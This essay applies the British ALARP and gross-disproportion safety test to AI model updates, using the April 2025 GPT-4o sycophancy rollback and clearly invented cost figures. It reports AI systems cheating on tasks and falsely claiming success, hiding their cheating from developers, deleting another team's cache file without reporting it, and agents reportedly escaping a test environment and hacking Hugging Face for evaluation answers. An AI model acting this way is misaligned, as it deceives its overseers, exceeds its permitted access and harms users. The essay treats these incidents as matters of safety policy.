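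Damage from cheating is easier to trace because it often leaves a record. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report. InternetUA mentions a case outside the tracker, in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. But a cheating rate counts such an event the same as a falsified spreadsheet.

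Some people expect minor cheating to predict worse behavior. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes this view, and InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. If that holds generally, a rise in trivial cheating is a warning about rare disasters, and a developer that counted only the trivial incidents would underestimate the risk by an unknown amount.

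### The people exposed and the regions of risk

A developer can usually estimate how many people will use an update, but it also has to ask how the risk is distributed among them. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), a team that included OpenAI researchers, did this for Codex, an early code-writing model. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, they assessed hazards by probability and severity and considered whether the harm would fall on particular groups. They warned that the hazards of machine-learning models are often poorly understood, which is still true.

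For a chatbot, HSE's hypothetical person at greatest risk would be someone who talks to it for hours every day while becoming manic or suicidal. Averaging this person's risk with the risk to people who ask for recipes would hide how high it is.

One possible division of behaviors, which has no official standing, is:

| Region | Possible examples | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Encouraging suicide, violence or sudden withdrawal from prescribed medicine; falsifying the results of a safety check | Hold the update almost regardless of cost |
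| Tolerable | Siding with users in personal disputes; abandoning correct answers about health or money; cheating at work and reporting success | Fix the regression unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Warmer greetings; too much praise for a harmless hobby | Follow good practice and take obvious, cheap fixes |

The examples describe kinds of behavior, but HSE's regions are levels of risk, so the examples don't map neatly onto the regions. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very good model will occasionally encourage someone to do something dangerous. If one such answer made a model intolerable, the old version would be intolerable too, and rolling back wouldn't help. The boundary of the intolerable region therefore needs to specify how often a behavior occurs, as well as which behaviors count.

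HSE could set its rates because industry had recorded deaths for decades. Nobody has a comparable record for chatbots, and borrowing HSE's figures gives strange results. HSE treats an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable for an individual, but across 500 million users that would mean 500 deaths a year. At 1 in 10,000, the upper boundary for the public, it would mean 50,000. ONR's boundaries for societal risk don't help either, because they cover single accidents, and deaths caused by a chatbot would happen separately.

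People also agree on what counts as a death, while whether an answer is harmful validation often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Telling someone that they were right to leave their partner may help a person escaping abuse and harm a person whose suspicions are delusional. Users disagree about validation too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines posts in which some users complained that constant validation could isolate people, and some lost faith in their own work once they realized the praise had been flattery. Others valued the support and compared it to established principles of psychotherapy. They would lose something useful if the boundary treated all validation as harm.

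For now, a short list of grave behaviors with a maximum rate for each seems more workable than a single boundary for sycophancy. The gross disproportion test would apply to any behavior less serious than those on the list but more serious than a matter of tone.

### The measures and what they would cost

The developer then lists what it could do about the regression.

| Measure | Effect on the added risk | Main sacrifice |
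|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Quick but partial, and sometimes the reverse of what was intended | Staff time and retesting |
| Retrain, or drop one ingredient | Can remove the cause | Computing, staff time and some of the update's gains |
| Delay the release | Keeps users on the old version while staff investigate | Income from the update arrives later |
| Limit the rollout | Exposes fewer people while evidence comes in | A slower release and more monitoring |
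| Do not ship | Removes all of it | All of the update's gains |

Changing the prompt takes the least effort, so a developer would nearly always have to try it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that strict instructions cut the rate of cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models, but four models cheated more. A prompt that changes the tone or adds an AI disclaimer would probably do little about sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that neither a machine-like style nor telling users that the reply came from an AI weakened sycophancy's effect on them.

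After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch. Limiting the rollout this way is fairer to the testers, who know they are testing something, but few of them will be in the middle of a crisis, so the trial could miss harm to people who are. A small trial also needs a signal other than user ratings, or it will only confirm that people enjoy the flattery.

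Under HSE's rules, a developer would count only its own costs. If users have to wait for better coding help, the developer would count their loss only as income it forgoes. But if the update makes users safer in another way, for example by handling suicidal users better, delay would prolong one risk to avoid another. HSE's example of the chemical tank and the drums suggests that the developer could then subtract the harm caused by the delay from the benefit of waiting.

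HSE lets a company count business lost during a shutdown to fit a safety measure as part of the measure's cost, so a developer could argue that it should also count the subscribers who leave when the flattery stops. But then the more users enjoyed a harmful behavior, the easier it would be to justify keeping it. A regulator that adopted the test should exclude income from the harmful behavior, though it would struggle to separate this from income due to ordinary friendliness.

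The developer must also assess separately the sacrifice that each measure requires. If one reward signal causes the regression, the relevant sacrifice is that of removing the signal, not of abandoning the whole update. Similarly, in Edwards it was the cost of supporting the weak roadways, not all of them.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. An update raises harmful validation from 2 to 5 cases per 10,000 high-stakes conversations. Users will have 5 million such conversations before the next update, so the regression adds 1,500 cases. If 1 case in 50 causes harm, and the developer values each harm at $100,000, the expected loss is $3 million. Fixing the problem before release would cost $8 million and return the rate to 2 per 10,000.

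The ratio of sacrifice to benefit is 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer must fix the problem. With a factor of 2, it may release the update as it is. Changing only the chance that a case causes harm gives very different results:

| Chance that a case causes harm | People harmed | Expected loss | Ratio | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 150 | $15 million | 0.5 | Fix | Fix |
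| 1 in 50 | 30 | $3 million | 2.7 | May release | Fix |
| 1 in 500 | 3 | $0.3 million | 27 | May release | May release |

The choice between a disproportion factor of 2 and one of 3 matters only if the chance of harm lies between about 1 in 38 and 1 in 56. Current evidence is too weak to distinguish even 1 in 10 from 1 in 500. The $100,000 figure is just as uncertain, because there is an official value for preventing a fatality but none for preventing a ruined friendship or a month of delusion. Arguing about the disproportion factor before anyone has measured the harm would be a waste of effort.

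The rates are uncertain too. Suppose the developer had run the 61,000 test conversations per version and found exactly the expected difference of 3 per 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about 0.9 to 5.1 per 10,000. Even if the chance of harm were known to be 1 in 50, the expected loss would then lie between $0.9 million and $5.1 million, and the ratio between 8.9 and 1.6.

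The developer bears the burden of proof, so its case for refusing the fix has to pass HSE's sensitivity test. The chance of harm could easily be 1 in 10, five times the middle estimate of 1 in 50. With a disproportion factor of 2, the developer would therefore need a ratio above 10 on the middle estimate to refuse the fix, and its ratio is only 2.7. That is enough to release the update without the fix if the middle estimate is right, but it fails the sensitivity test, so the developer would have to pay for the fix.

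Applied rigidly, this burden of proof would force developers to fix almost every regression whose harm nobody has studied. But a developer can also gather the evidence. If a $1 million follow-up study of users credibly showed that the chance of harm was 1 in 500, it would save the developer $7 million. So the burden of proof gives the company with the data a reason to study harm that it would not otherwise have.

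The order in which a developer considers measures can also change which ones it has to adopt. Suppose a new system prompt costs $100,000 and prevents $1 million of harm, a third of the total. The developer clearly has to adopt it. Retraining would then prevent only the remaining $2 million of harm for the same $8 million, a ratio of 4, so under a factor of 3 the developer would no longer have to retrain. If it had assessed retraining first, it would have had to retrain. HSE's objection to choosing a less protective option because it is cheaper suggests that the developer should assess the complete fix first and treat the prompt as a stopgap.

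Some users would also face much more risk than the average. In the middle case, the regression adds 6 chances in a million of harm per high-stakes conversation, so someone who has 300 such conversations in a year would face an added risk of about 1 in 560. If those people are few and the developer can identify them, protecting them specifically, such as by keeping them on the old version, might cost far less than $8 million. It would also mean monitoring people's most private conversations, a sacrifice that doesn't fall on the developer and that HSE's arithmetic would leave out.

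### What the test would have demanded before the GPT-4o launch

The test has to use what OpenAI knew, or could readily have found out, before April 24, 2025. By then OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy, so OpenAI could hardly have considered it a matter of taste. OpenAI also knew that the update rewarded answers users liked and that some testers had doubts. Georgetown Law cites Anthropic research from 2023 showing that models trained on human preferences often favor a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

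That was enough to require a measurement, and OpenAI, like the Coal Board, had not made one. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of sycophancy tests that a developer could run. Running them on both versions would have added little expense for a company that already put every update through a long series of evaluations, so it is hard to argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

The tests might have missed the problem. As Cheng and colleagues point out, earlier work mostly measured agreement with explicit claims, while the April update also validated people's doubts, anger and impulses. A good score would therefore not have ruled out the testers' concerns. The next step would have been to ask the testers what felt off and write conversations to probe it, including some with users who were angry, paranoid or about to stop taking medication. OpenAI could also have tested a version without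 the new reward signal to see whether it still felt off.

All this takes time, so the real sacrifice was a delay. Suppose a two-week delay would have cost OpenAI $5 million, which is another invented figure. With a disproportion factor of 3 and each harm valued at $100,000, ALARP would require the delay if it could be expected to prevent about 17 harms. With only a 1 in 5 chance that the model was worse and that further testing would reveal it, ALARP would still require the delay if a bad update would harm about 83 people, or 1 in 6 million of the 500 million weekly users. OpenAI couldn't have shown that the harm would be lower, because it hadn't measured anything relevant to it.

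The good A/B results showed only what OpenAI would lose by waiting, which was modest because the old version was still running and popular. OpenAI weighed those results against the testers' unease as if both were evidence on the same question.

ALARP would not necessarily have stopped the launch. If OpenAI had run the public tests, followed up the testers' doubts, found no problem and written down its reasons, it could have met the duty even if the update later turned out to be sycophantic. ALARP would probably still have required a staged release, which takes little effort and limits the damage if the tests miss something. OpenAI completed the rollout to all users in about a day.

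The duty would have continued after launch. OpenAI changed the system prompt within three days and then rolled the update back, which looks like what ALARP requires once the problem is obvious. However, one OpenAI model designer, quoted by Georgetown Law, said the system prompt at launch had itself had unintended effects. Whether ALARP also required OpenAI to go back further than the March version, and give up some capability, is a separate question that requires a sycophancy score for the March version. OpenAI didn't have that score when it decided how far to roll back.

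## Whether ALARP is a middle course between bans and cost-benefit weighing

The claim that ALARP is a middle course rests on three premises:

- A ban on any regression blocks good updates over small or uncertain losses.
- Weighing costs and benefits at par lets small gains to many users outvote serious harm to a few, and it favors whatever is easy to measure.
- The gross disproportion test avoids both faults.

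The premises about bans and about weighing costs and benefits equally hold in a narrower form, but the claim about gross disproportion is the weakest of the three.

### Whether a ban blocks too much

Nobody can meet a duty to remove every risk. Wolff points out in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* that even a perfectly maintained machine can malfunction, and that reducing risk as far as technically possible would mean a 10 mph speed limit and no coal mines. Sven Ove Hansson similarly argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk that if people had a strict moral right against any increase in their risk of death, nobody could drive through a town where others live.

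A ban on any measured regression would also block updates because of noise. With 100 independent behavioral tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an update that changed nothing would have a 99.4% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

Defenders of bans can answer that a ban need not cover every risk. Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* describes American "safe level" laws, which ignore cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, for example, requires pesticide residue on food to be low enough that there is a reasonable certainty of no harm, with an extra margin for infants. Such a law can work because it prohibits only significant risks. A developer could likewise refuse to ship any regression that puts users at significant risk of serious harm, but accept small declines.

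A ban on regressions is also much milder than a ban on mining. Users keep the old version while the developer repairs the new one, so the ban usually just causes a delay, which does little harm if the developer can fix the problem in a few weeks. The ban does more harm if nobody can separate the improvement from the regression, or if the old version is more dangerous in some other way, and it doesn't let the developer take either possibility into account. The premise therefore rules out a ban on every measured decline, but not a ban on significant risks of serious harm.

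### Whether weighing at par neglects the few

Keating objects to cost-benefit analysis mainly because it treats society as if it were one person. Someone can sensibly accept a burden for their own benefit, but when the benefit goes to somebody else, a single total no longer shows who bears the burden.

Hansson gives an example in which we must either expose one person to a 90% chance of death or expose each of 100 people to a 1% chance. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so minimizing expected deaths means choosing the first, which will very probably kill one particular person.

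The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose an update is worth 10 cents to each of 100 million users, or $10 million in total, and seriously harms 30 people, with each harm valued at $100,000. If a dollar of harm counts the same as a dollar of benefit, the update passes, and it would still pass if it harmed 99 people.

Keating also denies that harms and benefits are opposite ends of one scale. Blindness takes away a power that people need whatever their plans, while most benefits matter only to people whose plans they suit. His central case of harm is physical injury, and psychological impairment is nearly as central. On this view, months of delusion would count as harm, but a poet's disappointment at learning that the praise was flattery would not.

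Keating reports that legal scholars such as Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner take the opposing view, that the par level of precaution is the rational one because going further costs more than it saves. Wolff's figures from British transport show how much money can be wasted. One system to stop trains from colliding after passing a red light cost about £585 million, or between £5 million and £20 million for each life saved. About 3,500 people a year were dying on the roads at the time, and the same money might have saved ten times as many lives there.

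Those road users are separate persons too, so respect for individuals doesn't automatically favor the stricter rule. But Wolff doesn't think such figures prove that the spending is irrational, since people may reasonably want to reduce fear, or to give priority to preventing deaths that someone is to blame for. A private AI developer would also be free to keep any money it saved.

*A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2001) answers the complaint about measurement by arguing that environmentalists blame economic methods for errors made by the people using them. It points out that the same methods can show that nuclear power is not cost-effective and that conservation is. By this reasoning, an analyst who leaves out harm to users has done the analysis badly. That is true, but a developer close to a launch has ratings from many users and no figure for a ruined friendship, so it is likely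 to do the analysis badly.

Keating accepts weighing costs and benefits equally for things that money can replace. His example is the 1910 American case *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, in which a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged the dock. Saving the ship was efficient, and making its owner pay for the damage was fair. If an agent wastes $50 of a customer's computing time, the developer can likewise refund the money. The premise is therefore persuasive only for harms that nobody can repair.

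### Whether gross disproportion avoids both faults

The test clearly avoids the fault of a ban, since a developer may refuse a fix whose cost far exceeds the harm it would prevent. It is less clear that the test protects the few users who are harmed when many others gain a little. In the example with 100 million users, the gains are worth $10 million and the harm $3 million, a ratio of 3.3, so the gains would still outweigh the harm with a disproportion factor of 3. If each user gained a dollar instead of 10 cents, the gains would outweigh the harm even with a factor of 30.

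HSE's rule that a duty-holder counts only its own costs protects the few users harmed by an update better than the gross disproportion factor does. The rule excludes other users' gains from the comparison, except where forgoing those gains would reduce the developer's income.

A multiplier can't help with harms that the developer enters as zero, so the burden of proof has to cover those.

A factor that rises with the risk to the individual has a separate justification. Official values for preventing a death assume that people price risk in proportion to its size, but Wolff, in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, doubts that they must. Someone might play Russian roulette for £1 if the chance of death were 1 in 2 million. That person could refuse £1 million for a 1 in 2 chance without being irrational, even though the risk and the payment are both a million times larger. Values drawn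 from small risks may therefore understate what a large risk means to the person who bears it. This supports giving extra weight to the few users who face much more danger than average, but not applying a flat factor to everyone.

The American "feasibility" standard is another candidate for a middle course, which Keating places between safe-level rules and cost-benefit analysis. It requires a company to keep reducing a significant risk until the risk becomes insignificant or until going further would threaten the long-run health of the activity. A large AI developer could spend $8 million without threatening the activity. If the risk was significant, feasibility would therefore require it to spend that much even to prevent $300,000 of harm, whereas ALARP would let it refuse. ALARP is thus the nearer of the two to cost-benefit analysis, since feasibility is close to a ban for a rich industry.

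### The invented update under five rules

In the invented example, fixing the regression costs $8 million and prevents 1,500 cases of harmful validation. The table varies the chance that a case causes harm, with each harm valued at $100,000.

| Chance of harm | Expected loss | Ratio | Ban | Par | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $15 million | 0.5 | Fix | Fix | Fix | Fix | Fix |
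| 1 in 30 | $5 million | 1.6 | Fix | Release | Fix | Fix | Fix |
| 1 in 50 | $3 million | 2.7 | Fix | Release | Release | Fix | Fix |
| 1 in 150 | $1 million | 8 | Fix | Release | Release | Release | Fix |
| 1 in 500 | $0.3 million | 27 | Fix | Release | Release | Release | Release |

All five rules agree when the fix costs less than the harm it prevents. ALARP differs from weighing at par when the ratio of cost to harm prevented is between 1 and the factor, and from a ban when the ratio is higher than the factor. In these five rows, a factor of 2 differs from par only once, and a factor of 10 differs from a ban only once. Where ALARP falls between the two therefore depends on the chosen factor.

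The par column includes only the developer's costs. A full cost-benefit analysis would add what users lose while they wait. If 100 million users each lost 10 cents of value beyond what they would have paid, the total cost would be $18 million, and the analysis would permit release even in the top row, where 150 people come to harm. Under HSE's accounting, ALARP would still require the fix in that row with any factor above 1. The table also omits HSE's sensitivity test, which would change some of the results from release to fix.

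### Whether the test is only cost-benefit analysis with a multiplier

In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) aim to resolve the apparent conflict between ALARP and cost-benefit analysis. In *ALARP and CBA all in the same game*, Ale, Hartford and Slater (2015) observe that the two approaches seem to be opposite extremes.

The arithmetic makes them look much closer. A factor of 3 applied to a harm worth $100,000 gives the same verdict as a plain analysis that values the harm at $300,000. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP*, express the test as a formula. Slightly rearranged, it says that a design with risk *R* and cost *C* fails the test if some alternative has a lower risk *R′* and either costs less or satisfies:

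(*R* − *R′*) ÷ (*C′* − *C*) > *k*

Here *C′* is the alternative's cost, and *k* is a fixed amount of risk reduction per pound. If *R* is the expected number of harms and preventing each harm is worth *V*, setting *k* to 1 ÷ (*d* × *V*) turns the formula into the tilted rule with a disproportion factor of *d*. Like cost-benefit analysis, the formula trades safety for money at a constant rate.

Even a careful explanation can merge the two. To illustrate the British system, Wolff imagines a factory with 1,000 operators, where machines kill 1 in 10,000 operators a year. A modification would halve the risk, preventing half a death over ten years. At £1 million per death, Wolff concludes that the factory must install it if, and only if, it costs less than £500,000. This limit follows the par rule, whereas a factor of 3 would raise it to £1.5 million.

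The objection is right about the formula, but the duty includes more than the formula. A British duty-holder must also prove its case, leave other people's gains out of the calculation, and protect each group instead of offsetting one group's risk against another's. A cost-benefit analyst could adopt all these rules, and Keating recalls that Guido Calabresi, an early figure in the economic analysis of law, wanted to give special weight to constraints of justice. But an analysis that followed all these rules would amount to ALARP.

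### Whether the top region makes ALARP a ban

In the intolerable region, a duty-holder can no longer use cost as an excuse, so ALARP combines two rules instead of setting a single one between bans and cost-benefit weighing. Koopman and Widen would not see this as a defect. They define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is reducing total risk. Their example is a self-driving car that rolls through stop signs when it detects a clear intersection. Even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions and made the roads safer overall, people would probably still consider the car unreasonably risky because it automates breaking the law. Similarly, a developer could refuse to ship a model that encourages suicide more often, however much the update helps other users.

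Deciding where to put the boundary is harder. Hansson quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights still counts as a violation. Nozick thought a probability cut-off was hard to reconcile with a moral tradition in which stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

Hansson suggests that people have a right not to bear risks from others, which gives way only in some cases, such as when the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but all of them get to drive. By this standard, someone in a manic episode who gains nothing from better coding help has a strong complaint against an update that endangers them, even if the average user benefits. ALARP includes no test of whether the person at risk gets anything in return, so a developer that adopted it would need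 to add one when setting the boundary.

### Whether a developer can reach any verdict it likes

Suppose the developer may choose any chance of harm between 1 in 500 and 1 in 10, and any value per harm between $50,000 and $200,000. Neither range is absurd on present evidence. The ratio in the invented example could then be anywhere from about 0.3 to 53, so the developer could justify either verdict even if a regulator had fixed the factor at 10.

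A developer could also use its choice of baseline to avoid fixing a regression. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a company's baseline includes the risk it expects from competitors, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A developer could argue that its users would get the same flattery from a rival, so its own regression adds no risk. If every developer argued this way, none would have to fix its regression.

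Weighing costs and benefits at par is as easy to manipulate as ALARP, since it uses the same estimates. A ban is harder to manipulate because costs don't matter, but a developer can still pick a test that its update will pass. Koopman and Widen observe that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to interpret any standard in the cheapest way.

Outsiders can narrow the developer's choices by setting the disproportion factor, the value of each harm and the baseline before the results come in. Koessler and colleagues also suggest dividing a risk into separate events and giving each to a different assessor. Their example is a biological attack, but the method would also suit sycophancy. One assessor could estimate how often users in crisis ask for advice, another how often the model validates a dangerous plan, and a third how often users then carry it out. No single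 assessor could easily steer the final figure. The objection is therefore much weaker when other people supply the inputs, though it remains decisive against a developer that judges itself in private.

### Whether small regressions can add up

Suppose a developer releases twelve updates in a year, each with a regression that causes $500,000 of expected harm and would cost $2 million to fix. Each fix costs four times the harm it would prevent, so with a disproportion factor of 3 the developer may release all twelve updates without fixing them, accepting a total of $6 million of expected harm.

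Fixing the twelve regressions separately would cost $24 million, so the ratio is still 4 when they are added together, and the verdict is the same. The verdict changes if one measure can fix several of them. If a $10 million retraining run would remove all twelve, the ratio is 1.7 and the developer must do it. An assessor who looked at one update at a time would have compared $10 million with $500,000 and rejected the retraining every time.

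A system can fail the test even when each of its risks is as low as is reasonably practicable. Menon and colleagues give several reasons, one of which is that a safety measure, such as a set of software-checking tools, can cost too much for one system but be worth buying for several. Hazards can also interact. An operator who could handle any one emergency may fail when several happen at once, and a user who would notice one flattering error may miss it in a long conversation full of them. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a case of interaction, since each of its changes had looked beneficial alone.

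Other industries have the same problem. Koopman and Widen report that carmakers tend to analyze hazards one by one and consider a vehicle safe if no single hazard is unreasonable.

HSE's rising factor gives some protection, because later regressions face a stricter test as the total risk grows. A limit on the total would be more reliable. Koessler and colleagues report that the American space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A developer could similarly cap the total increase in harmful validation since a fixed older version. This cap would be a limited ban, which the gross disproportion test does not include.

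### Whether honesty should be weighed at all

All these comparisons assume that a developer may put a price on a dishonest answer. Immanuel Kant, who condemned lying whatever its consequences, would have objected. Keating cites Kant's claim that rational beings have a dignity "above all price", and takes it to mean that we should not value people in economic terms at all. Keating applies the idea to physical safety, but it fits deception at least as well. Deceiving a user takes away part of their control over their own decisions, which wrongs them even if no loss follows.

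The ethics of risk offers some support for this view. Hansson compares throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing one down without checking whether anyone is below. A calculation of probabilities doesn't obviously capture the moral difference between them. Wolff makes a similar point about house fires. The deaths are equally horrible whether the cause is a rodent, a careless electrician or an arsonist, but a society might still want to stop the arsonists first. Wolff calls multipliers a "crude way" to capture such concerns and would treat the cause of a hazard as a separate variable.

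The best reply is that a developer whose updated model misreports its work slightly more often has raised the probability that users will be misled, but has not itself lied to anyone. An absolute ban on raising probabilities fails here for the same reason as before. A developer could not demand a rate of zero either. In OpenAI's test with missing images, the newer model deceived far less often than the old one but still did so sometimes, and a rule against any chance of deception would have blocked that improvement too.

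Wolff's distinctions between kinds of fault help to separate the cases. A developer that trained a model to mislead users to keep them subscribed would be deceiving them deliberately. One that measured a rise in deception and ignored it would be reckless, and one that never tested for it would be negligent. ALARP addresses recklessness and negligence because it requires the developer to measure the risk and take it seriously. It is the wrong tool for deliberate deception, which a developer should rule out whatever the saving.

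It also matters who bears the risk. If a coding agent becomes faster but falsely reports success a little more often, the same customer gets the speed and the false reports. This is closer to one person choosing a risk for themselves than to sacrificing a few people for the many. Some customers would accept the tradeoff, but they can do so only if the developer tells them about it. If the developer concealed the regression, it would itself be deceiving customers, which no weighing of benefits against harms could justify.

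Even someone who rejects Kant has a reason to be stricter about honesty than about flattery, because dishonesty distorts the evidence needed to weigh costs and benefits. Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of its tasks and admits it half the time. After an update, it cheats just as often but admits it only one time in ten. A developer that relied on admissions would see the measured cheating rate fall from 5% to 1% and record the regression as an improvement.
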